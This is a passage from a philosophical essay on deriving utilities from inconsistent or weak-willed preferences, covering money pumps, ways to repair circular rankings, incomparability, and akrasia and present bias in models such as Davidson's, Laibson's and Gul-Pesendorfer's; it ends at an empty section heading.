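Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit. The smoker, by contrast, has definite preferences among quitting, smoking and cutting down, but they are circular. Under the proposal, each of them has the utilities that a consistent version of them would have. Whether this settles their utilities depends on what consistency requires and how many rankings would satisfy it.

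### The four axioms

Decision theorists usually take their standard of consistency from von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms apply to lotteries as well as outcomes that are certain. Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y that she strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y that she is indifferent. Let pX + (1 − p)Y be the lottery that gives her X with probability p and Y otherwise.

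| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons carry over from one pair to the next | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y | If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change a preference | X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0 |

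Continuity guarantees that, for some p, the smoker is indifferent between cutting down and a gamble on quitting. A mother violates it if she would accept no risk to her daughter's life, however small, for a nicer house. Savage's preferences in two choices about $500,000 violated independence. The options in each choice shared an 89% chance of the same result ($500,000 in one choice, nothing in the other), and changing only that shared result reversed his preference.

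Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)u(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X, so each sum is an expected utility. If we only want to rank world-states, not gambles over them, completeness and transitivity are the only axioms that apply, and they are enough as long as the number of states is finite.

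The theorem assumes preferences that are already consistent. It doesn't help the smoker, because it has no rule for making inconsistent preferences consistent.

### Paying to go in a circle

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that people who violate them can end up paying for nothing, as Baier's fruit trader did. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth $500 to you, but you prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. You start with A. For $20 a swap, the dean lets you trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

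Someone who knew the dean's plan could avoid losing money. Suppose the last swap costs $20 and the others are free. She can see that once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and $20 less. She prefers C to that, so she keeps C.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) presents a pump that works on people who plan ahead in this way. In a version with cents, Alice starts with A. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, someone offers to move her one step round the circle (from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A) for one cent. On Wednesday she will accept, no matter which one she holds. On Tuesday she knows this, so she expects that accepting will leave her one step further round than refusing would. She always prefers to be one step further round, so she accepts. She accepts on Monday for the same reason. Although she foresaw all of this,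 she finishes with A again and three cents less.

Rabinowicz himself doubts that this proves her irrational. Gustafsson is more confident, and thinks money pumps show that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he can offer only something close to a money pump.

Arif Ahmed argues in *Rational choice* that circular preferences can be perfectly rational. He counts a person's choices as irrational only if we could talk her out of them by her own standards. We could do so if some series of decisions would lead her to an outcome that she wouldn't have chosen from everything available at the start. Let T be a series of decisions, T* the set of all its possible outcomes, C(T*) the outcomes she would accept in a straight choice among them, and C*(T) the outcomes that her step-by-step choices might bring her. She is rational if, for every T,

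C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

One of Ahmed's examples of failure is a guest who wants exactly one glass of wine when he can have none, one or two, but who always takes two when he can have only one or two. If his host offers him a glass and then a second, he will have either none or two.

Circular preferences can pass this test. Suppose that Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she has two options, but would accept either A or B if she had all three. However we divide the three options into smaller menus, at least one menu contains B, and from any menu that contains B she takes A or B. So she can always pick a menu that leads to an option she would accept. In the three-day pump, she might accept any result except A minus three cents, which she can rule out by refusing on Monday.

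Ahmed applies the same idea to a case about pain. Once a week for 100 weeks, a man can accept $10,000 in exchange for a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. He prefers each increase to stopping where he is, but if he could choose from the whole range of states, he would never choose the last, in which he is a millionaire in constant agony. Ahmed thinks these tastes are rational, and that the man only has to refuse at some point. Many stopping points would be defensible, and his tastes needn't pick out one of them.

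This defence doesn't cover every circle. If the smoker would accept only quitting when offered quitting, smoking and cutting down together, we could make her choose first between two menus, "quit or cut down" and "smoke or cut down". She would cut down if she chose the first and smoke if she chose the second, so she could never end up quitting, which is what she wanted. By Ahmed's own standard, she has a reason to change. Only people who would accept at least two of the three options can be content with a circle of three, and they have no single favourite for a ranking to put on top.

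Even someone who loses money might deny that she has a reason to become coherent. The dean's victim can say that each $20 bought her a contract she preferred. She ended up worse off than she began, but she regards each of the three steps as an improvement, and she can ask why the one comparison should count for more than the other three. Her reply is logically fair but would be hard to act on. Whichever contract she considers signing, she would rather have another, so thinking for longer never brings her to a decision. She would probably want a way out. The post *Consistencies as meta-preferences* treats consistency in this way, as a preference that people may have about their own preferences.

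A defender of the proposal does not need to settle this argument. Even if the smoker's circular preferences are rational, they cannot be represented by utilities, so the proposal still has to identify the ranking she would give if her preferences were not circular.

### Ways out of the circle

Of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations of the smoker's three preferences, six are rankings and two are circles. Reversing any one preference in her circle gives a ranking, with a different option on top each time. Reversing two preferences gives the other three rankings, one for each pair reversed.

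A natural rule is to change as few preferences as possible. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav represents a person's preferences as arrows between options and looks for the rankings that require changing the fewest arrows. This works well when only one preference among many is odd. Suppose someone ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D, except that she prefers D to A. Reversing that preference removes every circle, and no other single reversal would.

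With a circle of three, however, the rule produces a three-way tie. If a person has 20 separate circles of three, with everything in one circle ranked above everything in the next, there are 3²⁰ tied repairs, or about 3.5 billion. niplav counted the tied repairs for every pattern of preferences among up to five options, far fewer than a ranking of world-states would include, and conjectures that the average number grows without limit as options are added.

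Strengths of preference can single out one ranking. Suppose the smoker prefers quitting to smoking with a strength of 2, smoking to cutting down with a strength of 5, and cutting down to quitting with a strength of 1. The obvious way to make these preferences consistent is to reverse the weakest one, which ranks quitting first, smoking second and cutting down third.

niplav also examines HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues developed for combining ratings from many people. It gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores as close as possible to the stated strengths, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. For three options the calculation is short. If the strengths really were differences between scores, they would cancel out on a trip round the circle and add up to 0. The smoker's add up to 8, so we subtract a third of that, 8/3, from each. Quitting then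 beats smoking by −2/3 (in other words, it loses), smoking beats cutting down by 7/3, and cutting down beats quitting by −5/3. Scores of 1 for smoking, 1/3 for quitting and −4/3 for cutting down fit these differences exactly.

HodgeRank ranks smoking first because she prefers it so strongly to cutting down. Reversing the weakest preference ranks quitting first instead. Both methods are sensible and use the same preference strengths, but they disagree about whether quitting has more utility for her than smoking. If all three strengths were equal, HodgeRank would give every option a score of 0.

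It is also unclear how we would measure the strengths of preferences. The standard method uses gambles, but it produces a single scale only for people who already satisfy the axioms. We could ask the smoker what she would pay to move from one option to another, but people's prices depend heavily on how the question is asked.

niplav compares the two methods on several further criteria. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so it can take impractically long when there are many options, whereas HodgeRank is fast and always gives one answer if we allow ties. Neither method reliably protects the parts of a person's preferences that were in order. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not over food in general. We would like a repair to leave the preferences among fruits alone, but either method may reverse some of them.

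niplav proves that no method can protect all such parts while keeping the number of results manageable. Take the 20 circles again. There are 3²⁰ ways to pick one preference from each circle, and each selection is consistent. A single ranking can respect at most two of the three preferences in each circle, so it can contain at most 2²⁰ of these selections. To make sure that every selection survives in at least one ranking, a method must return at least 1.5²⁰ rankings, which is more than 3,000.

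A reader of *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft by niplav, suggested that repairs should also draw on people's views about their own preferences. This seems to me the most promising idea. If the smoker regards her preference for one cigarette a day over quitting as wishful thinking, that is the one to give up, and quitting ranks first. But this result depends on her opinion of her preferences, since any of the three repairs would have made them consistent. Someone with no such opinion would still have three rankings to choose from.

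### Gaps that consistency leaves open

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Completeness only requires an agent to rank every pair of options, and leaving a pair unranked is hardly a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best and so has no need to rank the other four.

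The philosopher with offers from Oxford and Sweden may have a gap of this kind. If so, another £500 a year from Oxford might not settle the matter, though it would if he were indifferent between the two.

Many philosophers would call his two options incomparable. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they may instead be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She considers Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Neither seems more creative than the other, and making Mozart slightly more creative wouldn't put him ahead. But Mozart is plainly better than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist. Suppose Talentlessi improves in tiny steps until he is Michelangelo's equal. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two artists who can be compared into two who can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

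That argument is open to doubt, because tiny steps can add up to a change of kind. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, but removing enough grains does. Broome thinks comparisons like this are vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better. Who is right makes little difference for a utility function. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal, so numbers can't represent parity or incomparability. If the comparison is vague, several rankings fit equally well. The proposal gets its single ranking only if the philosopher has a preference he hasn't yet discovered.

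The gap in his preferences may expose him to a money pump. Suppose he gives up the Oxford job for Sweden, and then gives up Sweden for the Oxford job at £500 less than the original salary. He has no preference against either swap, so he may end up with something plainly worse than he started with. But he has no preference for either swap, and he could refuse the second because he remembers what he gave up. As *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out, arguments of this type exclude that kind of reason by assuming that only the options still ahead of a person affect what it is rational for her to do. Even if we accept the assumption, the pump would show only that he ought to have some preference, since preferring Oxford and preferring Sweden would protect him equally well.

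### Maurice's holidays

We have to be able to recognise an inconsistency before we can repair it. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes a traveller called Maurice. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in.

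Maurice can reply that his preferences only look circular because we have counted staying at home as one option when it is two. Staying at home is merely restful if he could have gone to Rome, but cowardly if he could have gone climbing. He can then rank all four options without a circle, from best to worst: a restful time at home, Rome, the mountains, and a cowardly time at home.

Maurice's defence is reasonable, but anyone could use it. He has made three choices, each between two options. If we describe every option partly by what he would be turning down, there are six options, each of which appears in only one of his preferences, so his preferences can't form a circle. World-states make this defence particularly easy, because they are complete histories and so include what people turned down. The dean's victim could say that holding A after three swaps isn't the same as holding it at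 the start. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that money-pump arguments assume past trades don't affect what a person now prefers.

Sometimes the defence is obviously right. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* mentions a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. She repeatedly pays to travel in a circle, and nobody would think her irrational.

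Broome concludes that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is probably something a rational person can care about, whereas the position of a cake on a counter isn't. But then we need a view about what is worth caring about before we can test anyone's preferences for consistency. Broome directs the argument at people who follow Hume in thinking that preferences are irrational only if they are inconsistent. The proposal is Humean in this sense, since it lets people rank world-states however they like so long as the ranking is consistent. If its defenders adopt Broome's solution, the ranking no longer comes entirely from the agent.

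Another option is to let the agent decide which differences matter. Joe would say that he doesn't care where the cake is, and Maurice would say that he does care about cowardice, so Joe's preferences are inconsistent and Maurice's are not. This suits a view that bases utility on judgement, because Maurice can judge that one of his two ways of staying at home is worse even though nobody could offer him a choice between them. If he had that choice, he would be turning down neither Rome nor the mountains. The drawback is that we have to trust what the agent tells us. Someone determined not to change his mind can always find that some small difference matters to him, and no choice we could offer would prove him wrong.

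### Choosing again

If the agent's own view decides what counts as an error, we can ask people whether they regard their violations of the axioms as errors. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this in 1974, with 29 subjects and imaginary gambles. They showed people arguments for and against the principle that Savage's original preferences had violated, and found that those who violated it tended to stand by their choices. Humphrey and Kruse recently found something similar with real payments.

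Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different answer. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, abstract rules and asked whether they wanted each rule applied on their behalf or would rather choose for themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each of six standard axioms, with 83% accepting transitivity and 83% accepting independence. Only about 11% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, so most people weren't just agreeing to everything.

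The same people then chose between lotteries. Among them, 43% of those who had accepted transitivity violated it at least once, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated it. People who had accepted an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who hadn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between an axiom and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

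Critics suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look more attractive. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the opposite rules. They also let people revise all of their choices, whether or not they had accepted the axiom, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axiom. They tested four axioms on 237 subjects in Bonn, which gave 948 cases. In about 59% of them the person never violated the axiom, and in about 16% the behaviour was hard to interpret. The other 25% were clear violations. In roughly 70% of these, the person kept the offending choices and rejected the axiom. The rest were mistakes, which people corrected while endorsing the axiom. Transitivity did better than some of the other axioms, since 68% of people accepted it at the outset, but deliberate violations of it still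 outnumbered mistakes.

The reason for breaking an axiom was often supposed to be regret. In one of their problems, a random draw determines what each of two lotteries pays:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so lottery 1 is better if only the money and the odds matter. In an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose lottery 2. They may have noticed the last column, where anyone holding lottery 1 gets nothing and learns that she could have had the top prize. A person who wants to avoid that regret can use Maurice's defence, because getting nothing after missing €30 is a different outcome for her from just getting nothing. If the outcomes are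 described that way, she has broken no axiom, and Herweg and colleagues' count of deliberate violations may include many people like her.

The experiments show that many people will correct a conflict with the axioms once they see it, and that many others won't, particularly when they can see a reason for what they did. So they don't show that people generally accept or generally reject the axioms on reflection. Neither experiment tests completeness, because everyone had to pick a lottery whether or not they had a preference.

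Even people who want to obey transitivity may not know which choice to change. Under Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. If she chose C over A, she could obey the rule by reversing that choice, which would make A her favourite. But she could equally well start from her choices of B over C and C over A. The same rule would then require her to choose B over A, which would make B her favourite.

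## What is left when weakness of will is removed?

The proposal requires the agent to be consistent and free of akrasia. The second condition is there because the smoker judges quitting better and smokes anyway, though some philosophers have doubted that anyone can do that. It doesn't remove the circle in her judgements, because a strong-willed person can have circular judgements too.

### Acting against one's better judgement

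In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody who believes he could do something better will carry on with something worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains how R. M. Hare reached a similar view in the 1950s. Hare held that judging that you ought to do something is partly telling yourself to do it, and that you can't sincerely accept that order and then disobey it when you are able to obey. So a smoker who says she ought to quit but lights up anyway is either unable to stop herself or doesn't really think she ought to quit. She may mean only that most people would say she ought to. If Hare is right, there is no weakness of will for the strong-willed condition to remove.

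J. L. Austin gave an example that doesn't seem to fit either description. At a college dinner, the ice cream is divided into one segment per guest, and he takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't lose control of himself or snatch at the dish. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

Donald Davidson was certain that such acts happen, and in 1970 he tried to explain how they could. By his definition, an agent acts akratically if she intentionally does *b*, believes she could do *a* instead, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. The puzzle comes from two principles that both look true:

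> P1. Someone who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, does *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
>
> P2. Someone who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Suppose a smoker intentionally lights a cigarette that she believes she could refuse. By P1, she doesn't want to refuse it more than she wants to smoke it. By P2, she therefore doesn't judge that refusing it would be better. So it seems that she isn't acting against her judgement.

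Davidson's solution was to distinguish the conditional judgement that refusing is better in the light of all these reasons from the unconditional judgement that refusing is better. The Encyclopedia compares the first to Hercule Poirot noticing that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard, but not yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. An akratic smoker sees that her reasons favour refusing but doesn't conclude that refusing is better, so her smoking is consistent with P1 and P2. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons they have.

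Most later philosophers think Davidson still ruled out too much. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has failed to reach a conclusion about what is best.

### Giving up a resolution

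Richard Holton argues that weakness of will differs from akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. The man is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and keeps giving in. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but Holton doubts that we would call him weak-willed. For Holton, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution, an intention that people form partly to defeat temptations they expect to feel later. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concede that this isn't quite what people ordinarily mean. Their surveys suggest that the everyday notion is a loose cluster that includes both akrasia and broken resolutions, and that people also consider whether the act is morally bad.

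The distinction matters for the proposal because temptation can change a person's judgement as well as her behaviour. Holton points out that someone may do what she now judges best, although she wouldn't have judged it best in a cooler moment. Suppose a smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, then decides on Monday that another week of smoking can't matter. She isn't akratic on Monday, so removing akrasia wouldn't change her ranking that day.

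Removing weakness of will in Holton's sense would bring back Sunday's ranking, but only if it was unreasonable for her to revise her resolution. Sometimes revision is sensible. A man who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one, should drink. So we need a view about which resolutions a person should keep. Holton defends willpower on the grounds that people who have it do better at achieving their long-term goals. That is a good reason to want willpower, but it assumes that the long-term goals are the ones that count.

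### Judgement or choice

The proposal faces a dilemma here. A person's ranking of world-states could consist in what she judges or in what she would choose.

If the agent's ranking consists in her judgements, requiring that she not be weak-willed seems to add nothing, because a stronger will changes her actions but not her judgements.

If the ranking consists in her choices, the condition turns a preference for smoking into a preference for quitting. But to work out what she would choose without akrasia, we first have to know what she judges best. Once we know that, her hypothetical choices tell us nothing more. (This is a narrower complaint than the one about an "inner rational agent", because it accepts that she has a ranking and asks only what the condition adds.)

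If the ranking consists in unconditional judgements, Davidson's distinction explains how removing akrasia could change it. On his account, the akratic smoker hasn't judged unconditionally that refusing is better, but she would if she obeyed the principle of continence. This explanation works only if people like Sam are impossible. Her new ranking would also copy the conditional judgement she had already made, so the proposal could have referred to that judgement directly.

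A defender could instead accept that the ranking consists in judgement and treat the strong-will condition as advice to economists not to infer the smoker's ranking from her cigarette purchases. This advice is useful, but it isn't part of a definition of utility.

The most promising reply is that the condition should also remove the effects of temptation on judgement. It would then make a difference to the smoker who changed her mind over coffee. It is hard, though, to say which of her judgements temptation has distorted. On Monday she gave a lot of weight to a craving, but on Sunday, when she had no craving, she may have underestimated how bad the first week would be.

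### Exercise tomorrow

The model adds up how good each period will be, with extra weight on the present. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, writes a person's utility at time *t* as

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount for delay, and β is a further discount on everything in the future. A person with β below 1 is "present-biased". To keep the arithmetic simple, Laibson sets δ = 1 and β = ½, so anything in the future counts half as much as it would now, however distant it is.

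Suppose that exercising costs 6 on the day and yields 8 the day after, and that not exercising is worth 0.

| When she considers it | Value of exercising |
|---|---|
| The day before | ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1 |
| On the day | −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 |
| Either day, with β = 1 | −6 + 8 = 2 |

She plans to exercise, and when the day comes she declines. She can then make the same plan for tomorrow, with the same result.

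People do reverse their choices in this way. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, 74% of subjects chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate to eat straight away. In another experiment, 66% picked a light film over a serious one for that evening, but only 37% did so for the next week. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, shows how the model could produce this. Suppose *Four Weddings and a Funeral* is worth 7 while you watch it, and *Schindler's List* is worth 4 while you watch it and 4 later. With later values halved, the comedy wins tonight by 7 to 4 + 2 = 6, but loses for next week by 3.5 to 4.

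Halving the weight given to the future probably exaggerates the bias. With the costs and benefits above, she will keep her plan if 8β is greater than 6, that is, if β is above 0.75. Laibson reports an estimate of 0.70 from American households' saving and borrowing, and 0.82 and 0.93 from experiments in which people did tedious work. She would stay at home at 0.70 but exercise at 0.82 or 0.93.

Setting β to 1 removes the bias and makes the person who acts agree with the person who plans. Only the ranking of the person who acts changes, because the planner was comparing two future amounts, and multiplying both by β never affected which was larger. Removing the bias therefore means adopting the planner's ranking, and it isn't obvious what justifies that.

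One argument for the planner is that she has more support. The woman wants this exercise session a week before it and a day before it, and she is glad of it the day after. She objects only on the day itself, but that is also when she has to make the effort. If most residents of a street voted that one of them should clean all of it, their majority wouldn't make the arrangement fair.

Economists sometimes stipulate the answer. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics (2025)* observes that a welfare criterion may treat a person's long-run utility as authoritative and count episodes of short-run dominance as mistakes. This is a decision about what to count as welfare, and no measurement of β could show that it is correct. Economists also commonly treat the person as a series of selves and call one outcome better than another only if it is better for some selves and worse for none.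 This standard, known as the Pareto criterion, gives no verdict on whether she should exercise. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation (2026)* proves that long-run utility violates the paper's version of the Pareto criterion, even for a person with no present bias.

A better argument for the planner is that some people bind themselves in advance to what she would choose. A bank in the Philippines offered randomly chosen clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set, and 28% accepted. In another trial, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but the quit rate among everyone offered the deposit was three percentage points higher than in the control group. In one of the work experiments, 48 of 80 people chose to commit themselves to a plan, though most wouldn't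 pay to do so.

The people who refuse such offers may still side with the planner but not expect to need help. In the experiment that gave the estimate of 0.82, people predicted a β of 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves, so they foresaw other people's lapses but not their own. The weakness of this evidence is that locking up her savings shows only what someone wants while the temptation is still in the future. Once she is standing in the shop, she might pay to get the money out again.

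### Bargaining with oneself

The psychiatrist George Ainslie does not assume that either side of the conflict is the real person. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes him as viewing an agent as a collection of time-slices that may compete with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ainslie holds that people naturally discount the future so steeply at short delays that they prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later. They resist this preference by bargaining with their future selves. A person predicts from today's choice what she will do on later occasions, and makes a personal rule about what will count as a lapse.

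In the exercise example, suppose she believes that if she goes today, she will also go to the next *n* sessions, and that if she stays at home, she will miss them all. Today's session is worth −2 to her and each later one is worth 1, so going is worth *n* − 2. With only three later sessions, she prefers to go, even though her present bias has not changed.

Holton doubts that people can always justify believing that one lapse dooms the project, since many smokers quit only after several attempts. But a ranking of world-states doesn't need this belief, because each world-state already includes what happens later. If we ask the agent on the day to compare a history that includes a year of exercise with one that includes none, she ranks the year of exercise higher, just as the planner does.

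The remaining disagreement is about when to start. On the day, a history in which she begins at once is worth *n* − 2 and one in which she begins tomorrow is worth *n*, so she would rather begin tomorrow. The day before, the first history was worth *n* + 1 and the second was worth *n*. Holton's smoker is similar. She prefers giving up soon to never giving up, and she prefers smoking this cigarette to resisting it. She could satisfy both preferences if this cigarette were her last.

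This helps the proposal. Someone whose choices change every evening may still rank quitting above smoking at every moment of her life, so we can rank those two world-states without choosing which moment's ranking to use. We do have to choose for pairs that differ by a single cigarette or a single day.

### Temptation as a cost

The present-bias model describes a person whose preferences change. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes temptation without any change of preference. In its example, someone thinking about lunch in the morning wants a vegetarian meal but knows she will crave a hamburger at noon, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant. The model describes how she ranks menus, which are sets of options she will choose from later.

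Let *u* be her "commitment ranking", which measures how good each option is when nothing else is on the menu, and let *v* measure how tempting each option is. The value of a menu *A* is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

She chooses the option with the highest total of *u* and *v*. The cost of self-control is how much more tempting the most tempting option is than the one she chooses.

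Suppose going to the gym has *u* = 2 and *v* = 0, and staying on the sofa has *u* = 0. If the sofa's *v* is 1, going to the gym scores 2 and staying scores 1, so she goes. Resisting the sofa reduces the menu's value by 1, so the menu with both options is worth 2 − 1 = 1. That is more than the sofa alone, which is worth 0, but less than the gym alone, which is worth 2. If the sofa's *v* is 3, staying scores 3 and going scores 2, so she stays, and the menu is worth 3 − 3 = 0.

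The model offers a partial answer to the dilemma about judgement and choice. An observer can find out how she ranks the gym and the sofa from her choices between single-option menus, without asking what she judges best. She still makes these choices before temptation arrives, but relying on them doesn't favour her earlier self over her later self, because both have the same preferences.

However, the woman who stays on the sofa isn't making a mistake in this model. If she went to the gym, she would gain 2 but lose 3 to the effort of self-control, for a total of −1, which is worse than the sofa's 0. She would like the temptation to disappear, but while it remains she is right to give in. Her preferences are consistent and she acts on them, so the proposal has nothing to correct. In the present-bias model, her staying on the sofa is the standard example of a weak will. Gul and Pesendorfer note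 that when temptation always wins, their model predicts the same behaviour as the older model of changing preferences. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether there is any weakness of will to remove.

Their main assumption is that combining two menus gives something no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, someone might find a shop with both cake and crisps harder to bear than a shop with only one of them, which can't happen if only the most tempting option matters. But the idea that self-control takes effort doesn't depend on this assumption, and Holton supports it with evidence that people have higher blood pressure and a faster pulse when they hold back their emotions or control their attention. Self-control doesn't always take so much effort,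 since the people best at it may have habits that keep temptation away.

An ideally strong-willed agent is ranking worlds for the ordinary woman, so her ranking should also reflect the burden of resisting for that woman. If resisting really makes the ordinary woman worse off by 3, the ideal agent should rank the sofa above the gym, although she would go to the gym herself without hesitation.

### A gun to the head

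The economist Bryan Caplan goes further and treats most apparent failures of will as preferences. Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander and others on mental illness* (2020) quotes his thesis that most mental illnesses are "best modeled as extreme preferences, not constraining diseases". Caplan (2006) gives the example of an alcoholic who stops drinking when his wife threatens to leave. Caplan argues that if the threat worked, the man could have stopped all along, so his drinking was a choice.

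Caplan calls the general version the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun pointed at him, he can be sober but prefers not to be. In *Econlib's Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan accepts that ordinary illness can change what people want as well as what they can do, but he thinks incentives reveal an important difference. In another Econlib post, he says that a husband threatened with divorce over his drinking can respond at once, whereas nobody can stop being diabetic on the spot.

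The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, and Marginal Revolution quotes his best example. Alexander thinks that with a gun to his head he could keep from coughing, even with a chest infection. By Caplan's test, coughing would then be a preference. But it would be strange to infer that people with chest infections like to cough, or that the infection isn't why they cough.

The test also fails to show that people are never akratic. It distinguishes people who can't stop from people who can, and an akratic smoker belongs to the second group. Davidson's definition requires her to believe that she could do the better thing, so we should expect her to pass the test. Holton makes a similar point about people in an experiment who squeeze a handgrip until they feel they can't go on. He suspects that a large payment would get them to hold on for a few more seconds. He thinks people usually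 give in to temptation because resisting is hard, not because it is impossible.

Threatening a drinker with a gun also changes his options. If he puts down his glass to save his life, he shows that he prefers living to having a drink, but not that he prefers drinking to sobriety when nobody is threatening him. Caplan can infer that preference from the man's drinking only by assuming that people always do what they prefer, which is the point in dispute.

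Caplan is more convincing about how easily people claim to be weak-willed. Saying that you can't resist the sofa is more respectable than saying that you don't care about your health. Some people who describe themselves as akratic must be like Karen with her unread philosophy books. But Caplan's claim that "you still are the preferences you really have" doesn't help to identify those preferences when a person's wishes conflict. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Kling imagines someone who wakes with a hangover and aims never to get drunk again, but in the evening wants another drink more than he wants to keep to that aim. Kling sees no simple answer to whether anyone should treat or nudge him.

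### Wanting to want

A reader of Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, asked whether meta-preferences should override ordinary preferences. Several philosophers and economists suggested something like this in the 1970s. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt held that this second-order desire, a desire about desires, puts the addict on the side of abstaining. Richard Jeffrey wrote about preferences among preferences, and Amartya Sen proposed that people have "meta-rankings", or rankings of the preference rankings they might have.

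Such attitudes could help to justify siding with the planner. Suppose the woman on the sofa wishes she weren't so drawn to it, and that she wished the same the day before. Her preferences about exercise change overnight, but her view of those preferences doesn't, so someone who sides with the planner is relying on an opinion she holds on both days. This justification doesn't apply to someone who enjoys the sofa with a clear conscience.

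One objection is that a second-order desire is just another desire. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should have any special claim to represent the person. An addict might want to lose his craving only because he is ashamed of it, and he might wish he weren't so easily ashamed. If desires about desires have authority over ordinary ones, this further wish should have authority over his desire to lose the craving.

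Another problem is that wanting to have different desires isn't the same as wanting to act against the ones you have. World-states include people's desires, so a smoker can rank them in this order:

1. She doesn't want to smoke, and she doesn't smoke.
2. She wants to smoke, and she smokes.
3. She wants to smoke, and she doesn't smoke.

A smoker may like best a world in which she has no craving to smoke, but as long as she has the craving, she would rather give in to it. Similarly, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent likes the gym best when there is no sofa to resist. So a smoker's sincere wish to be free of her craving doesn't show that she would rather quit and endure the cravings than keep smoking.

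### Huckleberry Finn's better judgement

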